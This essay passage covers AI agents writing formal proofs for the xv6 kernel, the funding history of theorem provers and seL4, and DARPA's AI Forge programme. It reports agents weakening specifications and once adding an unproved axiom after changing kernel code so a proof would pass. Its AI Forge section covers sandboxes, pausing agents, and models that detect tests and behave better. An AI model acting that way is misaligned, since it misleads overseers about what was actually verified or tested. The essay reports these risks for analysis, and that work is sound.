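Even an unreliable AI system can write proofs, because a small, conventional program checks every step. A wrong proof wastes computing time, but the checker rejects it. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used this method on xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. They designed the overall approach, and AI agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote about 1.27 million lines of specifications and proofs. Other tools generated another 330,000 lines.

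The work took 102 days, including building a new verification framework. If both researchers worked on nothing else, weekends included, that is 204 person-days, or about 33 lines of kernel code per person-day. The equivalent rate for seL4, counting the proof and the tools, was 2.0 lines. By this rough measure, the labour per line fell by a factor of at least 16. AI may not account for the whole reduction, since the researchers could also build on a mature proof checker and an existing mathematical model of the processor.

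seL4's verified kernel runs on one processor core, whereas xv6's proof covers several cores at once, as well as interrupts, power failures and the exact binary that the machine runs. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one program cannot leak data to another, which was the central concern of military research in the 1970s. Their theorem also does not guarantee that the system ever produces any output.

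Nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify, and the proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. One of the kernel bugs was an integer overflow much like the one in binary search. The kernel didn't check for overflow when it counted the links to each file, so a user who created enough links could turn the count negative and later crash the machine.

The agents also handled code changes well. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times during the project, and each change moved addresses throughout the binary and broke proofs. For the 25 updates they could time, the median repair took 35 minutes and two human prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because a new check in the code required a change to the specification too.

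Claude subscriptions for the project cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers. Salaries for two researchers for more than three months would be far higher, so people were still the main expense. The researchers were also experts, so a defence contractor cannot use their speed to predict how fast its own programmers would be.

Smaller programs can need much less supervision. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language in which people write only the specification and an AI system writes the program and its proof. For three small programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost an estimated $47. Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost $1,026, about two-thirds of which went on making the programs faster. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026), most of the elapsed time went on the agent's search for proofs and very little on human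 feedback.

Results on seL4 itself are harder to interpret. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the kernel's proofs. But those theorems accounted for only 36.2 per cent of the lines of human proof in the benchmark, so the system must have done best on theorems with short proofs. The paper also estimates a 71.1 per cent saving in human effort, based on a simulation in which the system was given the first part of an expert's proof and had to finish it. This estimate may be too high, because the expert had already chosen the approach by then.

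### Deciding what to prove

A proof can pass the proof checker even if its theorem is not worth proving. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the completed tasks, and it replied that crash safety was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so it was true regardless of what a crash did to the user's files. An earlier design document had recorded the problem in a long list of details, but the researchers had not read the whole list.

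Agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. In one case an agent failed to notice a bug, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers guarded against this by listing every axiom behind the final theorem. They also kept specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files agents should not change.

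Most of the million-odd lines need no human review, because errors in the intermediate specifications would stop the final proof from going through. People do need to read the definitions in the final theorem, which include 1,591 lines on what the system may display, about 3,000 on the memory and devices, and 21,212 on the processor. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator and two real processors, they found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but they had wrongly modeled the disk as carrying out requests in order, and had to revise the model and part of the proof.

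*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) documents similar failures in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder for post-quantum cryptography worked for only one set of parameters. A faulty key-derivation procedure passed every check because nobody had specified the property it violated. The prover cannot catch such errors, but tests and human review of the specifications can.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 verified software projects, suggests that much of the remaining work is in preparing projects for proof. The AI models' attempts at the proofs cost about $18 to $53 per project on average, while people spent between several hours and a few days preparing each one, largely choosing material and reviewing definitions and specifications.

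AI can also draft specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes per program, and contrasts this with five months to specify and verify one real program by hand. These drafts can supply many of the intermediate statements that a proof needs. But a tool that infers the main requirement from finished code may repeat the mistake made on Autodin II, where the specification described what the programmers had already written.

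Cook says that deciding what to prove is by far the hardest part of the work. His example is a common rule that all data "at rest" must be encrypted. Proving that a system follows this rule requires defining encryption in a way that excludes a toy code from a cereal box. It also requires deciding whether data counts as at rest if it circulates endlessly through a network without ever reaching a disk. Engineers can use AI to explore such cases, but someone with authority over the system still has to choose.

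### Who would require a proof

Cheaper proofs weaken a common reason for not asking for them. As recently as 2024, *The seL4 Microkernel* warned that proofs about the software running on top of the kernel "can be prohibitively expensive". DornerWorks therefore relied on virtual machines for a representative military vehicle system. The xv6 and Djinnlang results suggest that proofs are no longer prohibitively expensive for small programs.

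But cost was never the only problem. Manufacturers working to the Orange Book found few customers for proof, and a panel description for the 2026 seL4 Summit describes a similar deadlock, in which companies will not invest in maturing the technology without a market, the market will not develop until authorities require the technology, and authorities will not require it until it is mature. AI could help the technology mature, but it gives programme managers no reason to put proof into a contract. Mills and colleagues quote an Army general who wants formal methods to enter at the start of the requirements process, before contractors build anything.

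Certification rules can even penalise developers who prove their software correct. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will apply fully from December 2027, and manufacturers who follow its official standards are presumed to comply. The draft standard for operating systems originally left out formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to pay for weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out. June Andronick, who worked on the original seL4 proof and now runs the seL4 Foundation, submitted three additions that recognise proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters have accepted all three, although the standard is not yet final.

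## Whether agency money caused the progress

Premise 3 is that the agencies' money caused foundational progress that would otherwise have come later or not at all. A funder can help a field in at least four ways:

- start a line of research that nobody else is pursuing;
- sustain the research through years when nobody will buy the results;
- join results that already exist into a working system;
- create demand, by buying the results or requiring others to use them.

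An agency could have started a line of research, sustained it, or created demand for its results, and each would leave different evidence. An agency that started the research should have paid for it before the first results appeared. An agency that sustained it should appear in the researchers' acknowledgements year after year, with few other sponsors. The effect on demand is the easiest to judge, because the Orange Book was meant to create demand for proof and few buyers appeared.

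### Where the provers came from

Proving anything about a program of useful size takes a theorem prover, software that finds proofs or checks the ones people write. The table lists the earliest funding that developers or historians name for the main provers and some of the field's best-known results.

| Result | Place and date | Early funding |
|---|---|---|
| Boyer–Moore prover | Edinburgh, 1971, then SRI and Texas | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research, by 1979 |
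| Edinburgh LCF, ancestor of Isabelle and Coq | Edinburgh, from 1973 | UK Science Research Council |
| HDM | SRI, 1970s | NSA |
| Gypsy | University of Texas, 1970s | US agencies concerned with computer security |
| Noninterference | SRI, 1982 | sponsor unclear, though agencies funded related work at SRI |
| ACL2, successor to Boyer–Moore | Texas, from 1989 | Defense Department, including ARPA |
| PVS | SRI, early 1990s | SRI itself |
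| CompCert | France, 2000s | INRIA, a public research institute |
| seL4 | Australia, 2004–2009 | NICTA, a public research organisation |

Robert Boyer and J Moore started their prover in Edinburgh, according to UT Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)*. Moore recalls on another UT Austin page that they were reacting to the popular provers of the time, which worked badly for program verification. By 1973 theirs could prove that a simple sorting program was correct.

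Boyer and Moore began receiving American money when they moved to SRI. Their user's manual, *A Theorem-Prover for Recursive Functions* (Boyer and Moore, 1979), acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and a contract with the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science funder. Judging by their reference numbers, the grant dates from about 1976 and the contract from about 1975. The two moved to Texas in 1981, and in 1989 began work on ACL2, which ran fast enough for industrial use. ACL2's *Acknowledgments* credit the Defense Department with initially making the work possible. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009), a thesis that Moore supervised, still thanks DARPA and the National Science Foundation. US security agencies clearly sustained this line of research, but they did not start it and they shared the cost with a civilian funder.

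HDM, a method for specifying a secure system in layers, is more likely to have been started by a security agency. According to SRI's *Formal software methods*, the NSA sponsored it because critical national security software had to be inviolable. MacKenzie and Pottinger also describe agency support as important to HDM and to Gypsy, which Donald Good and his colleagues built at the University of Texas. But SRI's early proofs relied on Boyer and Moore's prover, and Gypsy's prover was developed from one that Woody Bledsoe had written at the same university.

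The sponsors also did some damage. Once the NSA's evaluation centre had endorsed these tools for class A1, their developers had to convert them to run on Multics, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could have the tools. Stephen Walker, who had made verification his main investment, complained that the centre had "submerged" the technology without advancing it.

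The funding for noninterference is harder to trace. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer worked at SRI, where security agencies had funded information-flow research throughout the 1970s. SRI's *Formal Methods Program* (2025) describes a tool from that decade as a forerunner of their definition. The agencies probably deserve some credit for the question the 1982 paper addressed, whoever paid for the paper.

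By the time of PVS, the main influence at SRI was civilian aviation. Owre, Rushby and colleagues (1995) write in *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* that their experience with a model flight-control computer strongly influenced the prover's design. NASA's Langley research centre in Virginia lists SRI reports from 1991 on how such computers recover from faults and keep their clocks synchronised. SRI itself funded PVS.

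### The civilian ancestry of Isabelle and Coq

The provers behind seL4 and CompCert have a different history. In the early 1970s Robin Milner built an interactive prover called LCF at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, whose main sponsor was ARPA. He then moved to Edinburgh and built a new version with British civilian money. Gordon, who worked on that version, explains what was new about it in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (2015).

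Milner wanted users to be able to write their own programs for finding proofs, but a faulty program might then "prove" something false. He therefore made "theorem" a protected data type. Only the functions that carry out the rules of the logic can create a theorem, so a user's program has to call them. A faulty program may run forever or stop without a result, but it cannot return a false statement labelled as a theorem. A similar separation between searching for a proof and checking it now lets researchers accept proofs that AI agents write.

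Lawrence Paulson at Cambridge built Isabelle on these ideas, and Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand at INRIA built Coq. The seL4 team used Isabelle and the CompCert proof uses Coq, so both results that gave DARPA confidence in HACMS depend on work that a British research council funded. The research still had one American defence connection, through the Stanford laboratory, but ARPA funded research on artificial intelligence there, not secure software.

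### Why DARPA did not create seL4

seL4 was several years older than DARPA's HACMS program and had been a main motivation for it, according to Gernot Heiser, one of the leaders of the seL4 project. In *Clarification on seL4 media reports*, a post on his blog microkerneldude (2014), he was correcting several news sites that had credited DARPA with the kernel when its owners released the code in July 2014. Security Affairs, for example, ran the headline *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow*.

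The dates support him. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 20th Anniversary* (2024), the pilot project began in 2004 and the full project in 2005. The team stated hundreds of theorems before proving them and marked each gap in the proofs with the word "sorry". The seL4 Foundation's *History* records that they removed the last one on 29 July 2009, three years before HACMS began. iTnews' *NICTA open sources seL4 secure OS* attributes the kernel to 12 NICTA researchers and to staff and students of the University of New South Wales.

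DARPA's own managers also say that seL4 and CompCert came before the agency's HACMS programme. Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of the two systems was "crucial" to the decision to fund HACMS, because it gave the agency some confidence that the programme could succeed. They had reason to claim more credit for DARPA, so their account is good evidence. Xavier Leroy at INRIA published the core of the CompCert proof in 2006, and the whole compiler, with its proof, took three person-years.

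DARPA has a better claim to some of the later work on seL4. The 2009 proof showed only that the C code matched its specification. The team proved integrity in about 2011 and announced the proofs of confidentiality and of the binary code in 2013. HACMS had started by then, and Trustworthy Systems lists both topics among its activities in the project. But some of this work must have been well under way before HACMS began, since the team published a paper on noninterference for kernels four months later, in December 2012.

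An Australian public body had paid for the breakthrough, but DARPA's money became more important after 2015, when Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, absorbed NICTA. Heiser writes in *The seL4 Foundation* that research, development and community support then continued mostly with funding from DARPA and industry. Martin's *Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)* lists some of what DARPA was supporting by 2022, including a US training centre for seL4, secure networking software, and research on repairing proofs automatically.

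HACMS's main contribution was integration. Putting the kernel into real vehicles exposed problems that a laboratory proof would not. CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017) describes how the Australian team and its partners had difficulty deploying the system for building software from separate components, and improved their tools as a result. They also connected the system to a standard language that aerospace engineers use to describe designs.

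seL4's design, code, proof and proof tools took 22 person-years, which would have cost about $4.4 million at $200,000 per person-year (an invented but plausible figure). The HACMS air team spent roughly four times as much, $18 million, on two aircraft. A research council that had paid for the seL4 proof would have had little reason to pay for the helicopter as well.

### Solvers and model checkers

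Modern verification also depends on automated programs called SMT solvers, which extend the true-or-false solvers described earlier to numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. Without one, the seL4 team would have found it much harder to show that the kernel's binary matched its C code. They split the two versions into corresponding chunks and had a solver compare each pair.

SRI says it built the first advanced SMT solver, ICS, in the 2000s, and it followed ICS with Yices. Its timeline does not name the sponsors of either solver. Microsoft Research developed Z3, one of the most widely used SMT solvers. Much of the progress on the simpler solvers came through an annual competition among research groups from around the world, so no single sponsor can take credit for their 25-fold gain in speed between 2002 and 2011.

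Model checkers search every state that a design can reach for one that breaks a rule. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently invented the technique in about 1981. If either pair had lacked funding, the other would still have invented it.

One sponsor matters much less when several groups are working on a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has a 10 per cent chance of solving it each year. Three groups together have a 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, chance, so the average wait is 3.7 years. If a sponsor withdraws and one group stops, the chance falls to 19 per cent and the average wait grows to 5.3 years, a delay of about a year and a half. But if the sponsor was funding the only group, a problem that would have taken ten years on average is never solved. Solvers and model checkers resemble the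 case with several groups. Security kernels in the 1970s were closer to the case with one, since almost everyone working on them depended on the Air Force, ARPA or the NSA.

### The NSA's later support and Tokeneer

The NSA kept funding verification after manufacturers lost interest in class A1. Its magazine, The Next Wave, describes years of research on "high confidence software and systems" and the agency's part in building a national community of researchers and sponsors. The developers of seL4 presented their confidentiality and binary proofs at that community's annual conference in May 2013.

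Tokeneer is the best-documented project from this period. It controls access to a group of workstations in a secure area by checking a person's smart card and biometric data such as a fingerprint. The NSA had built the original system for its own research, and hired the British company Praxis to redevelop the core to EAL5, the third highest of the seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria. Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the program in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada with annotations that a tool can check against the code.

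The team was small. Praxis' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004) lists three people from the NSA, three from Praxis and two from another contractor, all part-time, and gives the development time as nine months. AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, gives the core's size as 9,939 lines and the total effort as 260 person-days, or 38 lines a day. The rate during the coding phase alone was 203 lines a day, so coding took about 49 of the 260 person-days. The remaining four-fifths of the effort went into specification, design, testing and other work.

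By the same measure, seL4's developers produced 1.8 lines a day, so Praxis produced Tokeneer's code about twenty times as fast. But Tokeneer had a much weaker guarantee than seL4's code proof provides, because Praxis relied on review and "semi-formal" checks at several stages.

Counts of Tokeneer's defects also vary. In 2004 Praxis reported none in the code and two in the user manual. The NSA released the code and documents in 2008, and Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) reported zero defects. AdaCore has since counted four. More people had presumably examined the code by then, and four defects in 9,939 lines is still only 0.4 per thousand lines.

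The NSA did not create the method. According to Praxis (2006), the company and its customers had already used it for fifteen years in aerospace, defence, transport, telecommunications and finance. Praxis also built iFACTS, the British air traffic system. The NSA paid for public evidence that the method worked. That evidence might have persuaded other buyers, but its benefit to research is easier to see than any increase in orders. The computer scientist Tony Hoare called Tokeneer a milestone in moving verification into industry and said that the published documents gave academics "unprecedented experimental material".

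### What would have happened without the agencies

The best argument for causation concerns the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, when few companies would pay for a proof and the small field could have disappeared if its members had taken other jobs. In 1983 Good, Boyer, Moore and two colleagues founded Computational Logic, Inc., which did contract research for government and industry and employed many doctoral students. UT Austin's *Mechanized Theorem Proving Research Group* lists more than 70 people who were part of the company or the university group over several decades. For comparison, the world had fewer than 200 verification specialists in the 1980s.

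These people took their skills elsewhere. Natarajan Shankar, who used the Boyer–Moore prover to check Gödel's incompleteness theorem, later helped create PVS at SRI. Ben Di Vito joined NASA's formal methods programme. Rockwell Collins, which later led the HACMS air team, supported ACL2 and used it to prove that one of its cryptographic processors kept programs isolated from one another. The field was still small in 2006, when a study that Fisher and colleagues cite estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts.

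Some of the early work also became useful only much later. SRI calls PSOS, its unfinished secure operating system, the "father of CHERI", a modern processor design that enforces memory protection in hardware. SRI worked on both, so it has an interest in claiming the connection, but PSOS took three decades to find a use, and commercial funders tend to abandon designs that take that long.

But other organizations also had good reasons to pay for proof. NASA wanted aircraft computers that would not fail in flight. NASA's *Selection Statement for Formal Methods for Life Critical Systems* (1994) explains that Langley had worked on flight-critical systems for more than two decades and had made much progress against physical failures, which left design flaws as the harder problem. *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (Butler, Carreño and colleagues, 2002) describes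 demonstration projects to pass the technology to US industry, much as DARPA later did with HACMS. MacKenzie and Pottinger thought in 1997 that leadership in verification was already passing from security to safety, where Europe was much stronger.

Chip manufacturers had an even more direct reason to pay for formal methods. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, and Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. A manufacturer has to replace a faulty chip and can't just send out a correction as a software company can, so a proof can pay for itself by preventing one mistake. Computational Logic proved that the division program for AMD's K5 processor was correct, and AMD later used ACL2 to verify arithmetic in its Athlon chip. AMD, IBM and others are also listed among ACL2's supporters.

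This is strong evidence that verification would eventually have found commercial sponsors. But AMD got its proof quickly because the Texas group already had a mature prover and people who could use it, after some twenty years of largely public funding. Without the Texas provers, the chip industry could still have turned to HOL Light, a descendant of Milner's LCF that Intel used, but it would have had less automation. Gordon notes that ACL2 can automatically prove theorems that take many manual steps in LCF-type provers, and that an attempt to reproduce its methods inside one of them did not match its generality or performance.

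When the Air Force withdrew its funding in 1976, work on security kernels was set back, but Boyer and Moore's prover had other sponsors and continued to improve. In 1978 it proved that every whole number greater than 1 has a unique prime factorisation. When Computational Logic closed in 1999, many of its former employees went to work on formal methods in industry, and ACL2 survived. The prover may have needed defence money in the 1980s, but by the end of the 1990s it had enough other users and sponsors to outlast the company.

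The evidence that agency money caused the progress is strongest for integration. HACMS combined a kernel, programming languages and design tools from several institutions in aircraft that flew, and no civilian funder was about to do the same. The agencies also did much to sustain the American provers and their users, although the National Science Foundation and later the chip industry shared that work. The agencies created much less demand for formal methods than they had hoped.

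Security agencies started only some of this research. They paid for the first serious attempts to define a secure computer and to prove that one met the definition, which few others had reason to do in 1972. seL4's confidentiality theorem still uses a form of noninterference. But civilian institutions started the lines of work that produced Isabelle, Coq, CompCert and seL4. So Premise 3 is true of the security questions and the integration, but only partly true of the proof methods. Without the agencies, verified kernels would probably have arrived some years later, and the first property proved about them might have been safety rather than secrecy.

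## Alignment and interpretability research funded for national security

Premise 4 is that agencies now fund alignment and interpretability research because their missions need assurance, the same reason they once funded formal methods. Most of the evidence comes from AI Forge, which began as one sentence in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Under the plan, DARPA would lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack). Its partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

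A month earlier, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had already urged more research on understanding and evaluating unexpected AI behaviour, because companies and agencies would not get the full benefit of AI unless they were confident it was reliable.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA, the participants agreed on the main research challenges. DARPA and its partners published 15 of these in June, five on each of the three subjects, and plan to revise the list every six months.

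The work of the 1970s began with requests from particular Air Force commands for multilevel computers, and the Anderson panel put a figure, though a doubtful one, on the cost of going without them. DARPA's report neither names a command that is waiting for the research nor estimates what unreliable AI costs the armed forces. The chief AI officers presumably spoke for real needs, but the public record describes those needs only in general terms. Like the contractors on the Anderson panel, the companies at the workshop also had something to gain, since DARPA tells them that AI Forge can help them "expand national security credibility".

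### The gap that industry will not fill

DARPA's main justification for AI Forge is that AI companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. The programme's manager writes in the slides *Frontier AI for National Security* that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026). Military systems have to work where mistakes can kill people, act faster than a human can supervise, connect to old equipment and pass strict certification. In contrast to DARPA's view, senior Air Force executives let work on security kernels lapse in 1976 partly because they believed industry would solve any problem worth solving.

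That belief is truer of some challenges than others. Few businesses would pay to keep an AI agent from copying Top Secret material into an unclassified report, because few handle such material. Most firms also have less reason than an army to worry that a foreign intelligence service will plant false examples in their training data. But AI companies lose business if their agents misread instructions and delete customers' records, so they have a commercial reason to make their models follow human intent, and they already employ researchers to work on it.

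DARPA has another argument, which does not depend on market failure. Marge points out that some research needs both enormous computing power and long, specialised work on a mission. Companies have the computers and universities have the specialists, so either would struggle to do such research alone. This seems especially true of interpretability, since a university team that can study only small models may learn little about the large ones agencies want to use.

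DARPA intends to fund the work temporarily, hoping to reduce the technical risk enough that AI companies will find the research worth funding themselves. Stephen Walker had similar hopes for computer manufacturers in 1978, but few of them found enough customers for the most secure products.

### The challenges closest to alignment

In the challenge on causal interpretability, DARPA wants methods that show which mechanisms inside a model produce a decision. Many existing methods find only correlations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sorts aerial photographs of lorries and labels half of them military. Researchers find an internal feature that is active in 90 per cent of the photographs with that label, and it turns out to respond to mud. To learn whether mud affects the decision, they switch the feature off and run the same photographs again:

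effect = share labelled military with the feature − share labelled military without it.

If the share falls from 50 to 48 per cent, the effect is 2 percentage points and the mud matters little. If it falls to 10 per cent, the effect is 40 percentage points, and an enemy could hide military lorries by washing them. The 90 per cent correlation is compatible with either result. DARPA also wants to predict how such mechanisms will behave under stress, which is harder because results from one set of photographs may not hold in fog or in a different country.

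A related challenge is to investigate failures that emerge only after many steps, without access to the model's internals. An agency that rents a commercial model could easily lack that access. Another challenge is to automate explanations, since experts cannot analyse every decision by hand. DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make operators trust a system too much.

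"Verifiable Steerability of AI Models", which covers goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, is the challenge most central to alignment research. A drone trained to follow convoys could misgeneralise, for example, if every convoy in its training data stayed on a road. It might learn to follow roads instead. It would pass every test until a convoy turned into a field, and then it would continue skilfully along the empty road. A search for software bugs would find nothing, because every component would be doing what training shaped it to do.

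DARPA's proposed remedy is a model that recognises the limits of its competence and asks for help when the stakes are high. If a wrong action does 100 times as much harm as stopping to ask, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 per cent. A model that estimates this chance at 0.5 per cent will go ahead, but if the true chance is 5 per cent, going ahead does on average 0.05 × 100, or five times, as much harm as asking. The remedy therefore depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. It may not help the drone at all, because following roads has always worked and the drone could estimate almost no chance of being wrong.

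In the control challenges, DARPA assumes that some such failures will get through. It wants sandboxes that limit what an agent can do, and ways to correct or pause it while it works. A sandbox could, for example, stop an agent that handles several classification levels from leaking data between them. This is the multilevel security problem of 1970, with an AI agent in place of an untrusted program. Bernard Peters of the NSA urged suspicion of programs in 1967, and DARPA recommends treating agents with the same suspicion. Unlike a Trojan horse, which an enemy plants, an agent could leak secrets because of an unintended flaw in its training.

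The last control challenge, "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance", is to make test results predict how an agent will perform in the field, including how often it will fail catastrophically. Simply counting failures is a poor way to measure rare ones because it requires so many trials. If an agent has a failure rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials.

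Even those trials would prove little if the agent recognised them as tests and behaved better than usual. DARPA therefore wants evaluators to disrupt the environment during a test, keep changing the benchmarks, and use red teams to probe for deception and goal drift. The results would be combined with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for use. Of the 15 challenges, this one is the most direct statement of the reason in premise 4.

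### The second agenda

DARPA has since reorganised the programme around nine challenges and made assurance a separate subject. The table compares the June list with the new one, as it appears in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform.

| Subject | June 2026 | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | causal methods; failures over many steps; automated explanation; agents; evaluating AI scientists | predict emerging failures; establish what caused them |
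| Control | steerability; records of a system's origins; sandboxes; intervention during operation; predictive evaluation | enforce authorised bounds; verify steerability as conditions change; control autonomous research |
| Adversarial robustness | poisoned training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | preserve missions against adaptive attackers; keep AI secure and available through disruption |
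| Assurance | no separate challenges | verify scientific results beyond human expertise; maintain mission assurance over time |

The words "over time" address a weakness of the Orange Book, whose evaluators often finished rating a product after its manufacturer had replaced it. AI models also change often, and an update can unintentionally alter their behaviour. Under the new agenda, researchers would work out when evidence about an old version still justifies trust in the new one.

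The new control challenge on autonomous research concerns AI systems that run their own experiments. In June, this danger appeared only as an example in the challenge on sandboxes. Verifying AI's scientific results is less clearly a matter of mission assurance. Agencies may need it to trust an AI system's findings, but a drug company would need it too, so it is an odd fit for a programme that exists because the market will not act.

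### Awards and selection

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information sent to universities in June, describes projects of up to a year costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The agency expected to make "several" awards a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives the ceiling in the first cycle as $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing. At $200,000 per person-year, the figure used earlier to price the seL4 proof, that pays for seven or eight people for a year.

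Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, with a summary of no more than five pages. Riverside Research, which administers the forum, passes the submissions to a governing council that DARPA and NSF lead. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners, and Riverside then negotiates their contracts. After 12 months, the winning teams demonstrate their results to the council. Other rules cover licensing and the nationality of researchers.

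On 26 August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first cycle had closed by 27 August. No award had been publicly announced by early December. If DARPA makes six awards a year (a guess at what "several" means), about one in twenty participating institutions will receive one each year.

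CAISI, one of the three partners, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*).

The centre's position is also uncertain. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November and that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while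 others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

The centre was still active in late November, when it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring the extra abilities people gain from AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But the uncertainty matters for AI Forge because CAISSI is the partner specialising in standards, and DARPA wants the research to lead to common standards. A loss of support from above also ended the Air Force's kernel programme in 1976.

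### CLARA and other programmes

CLARA, another DARPA programme, is technically closer to formal methods. It combines machine learning, which is flexible but hard to explain, with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists funding of up to $2 million per project, for 15 months with an optional nine more. Some teams will develop the theory, algorithms and open-source software, and others will build a library that lets the teams' systems work together.

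One possible application is medical decisions for patients with several conditions. A learned component might extract facts from a patient's records, such as an allergy to penicillin, and a reasoning component would then apply the rules for prescribing. A doctor could check every step from the facts to the prescription. But if the decision depends on ten facts, the learned component gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). In the remaining cases, the reasoning would be valid but start from a false premise, like the proof of binary search that assumed unlimited whole numbers.

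CLARA fits premise 4 well because its aim is high assurance. It is less relevant to alignment because its teams build new systems from parts chosen for their clarity. AI Forge, by contrast, is meant to help agencies understand and control the large models that companies already sell. DARPA is also seeking proposals that use formal methods, control theory and game theory to develop decentralised groups of AI agents.

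AI Forge's government sponsors include Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the armed services and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. GovSignals does not report how much they contributed, so its list of sponsors is better evidence of interest than of spending. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on formal verification through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's teams.

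### How the sums compare

Six AI Forge awards a year at the first-cycle ceiling would cost $9 million, or about 0.2 per cent of DARPA's budget, plus computing. CAISSI's entire budget is $10 million a year. ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British body. Neither body spends all its money on alignment, since both also test models for other dangers.

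Philanthropists and civil bodies had committed comparable or larger sums before AI Forge began. In February 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to give about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project that July with £15 million from public and private backers.

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment alone. To use invented figures, a company with 100 alignment researchers at $1 million each, including computing, would spend $100 million a year, or eleven times the $9 million estimated for AI Forge. According to Marge's slides, $3 trillion has already been spent on AI, so the AI Forge estimate equals $3 for every $1 million of that spending. AI Forge hopes to make use of this investment by giving universities access to the companies' models and computers.

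Security agencies were far more important to security kernel research in the 1970s, when they were almost its only sponsors, than they are to alignment research today. The Anderson panel's complete plan would have cost about $30 million in 1972, or well over $200 million at today's prices. The government never paid for all of it, but at $9 million a year, AI Forge would take more than twenty years to spend as much. If DARPA stopped funding alignment, most of the field would continue. DARPA's money could still make a difference on problems that only security agencies care about, such as agents that handle classified data.

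### One year and several decades

The Anderson panel reported in 1972. The seL4 developers finished their code proof 37 years later, and the kernel flew in Boeing's helicopter six years after that. HACMS started with a finished kernel and still ran for four and a half years, in phases of 18 months. Each phase was longer than a whole AI Forge project.

Three AI Forge awards would pay for about 22 person-years, which is what seL4's design, code, proof and tools required. But three teams working for one year could not have produced seL4, because most of the later steps depended on earlier ones. The seL4 team had to settle the specification before it could finish the proof, and it had to improve its tools as it discovered what they lacked.

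Universities can compete again in later cycles, roughly every six months, but they have no guarantee of further funding. If a team that has won one award had an even chance of winning another each year, it would have about a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of staying funded for five years. With an 80 per cent chance each year, it would have a 41 per cent chance. A sensible researcher would choose a question that can produce a demonstration within 12 months, and would hesitate to promise a doctoral student four or five years on a harder one.

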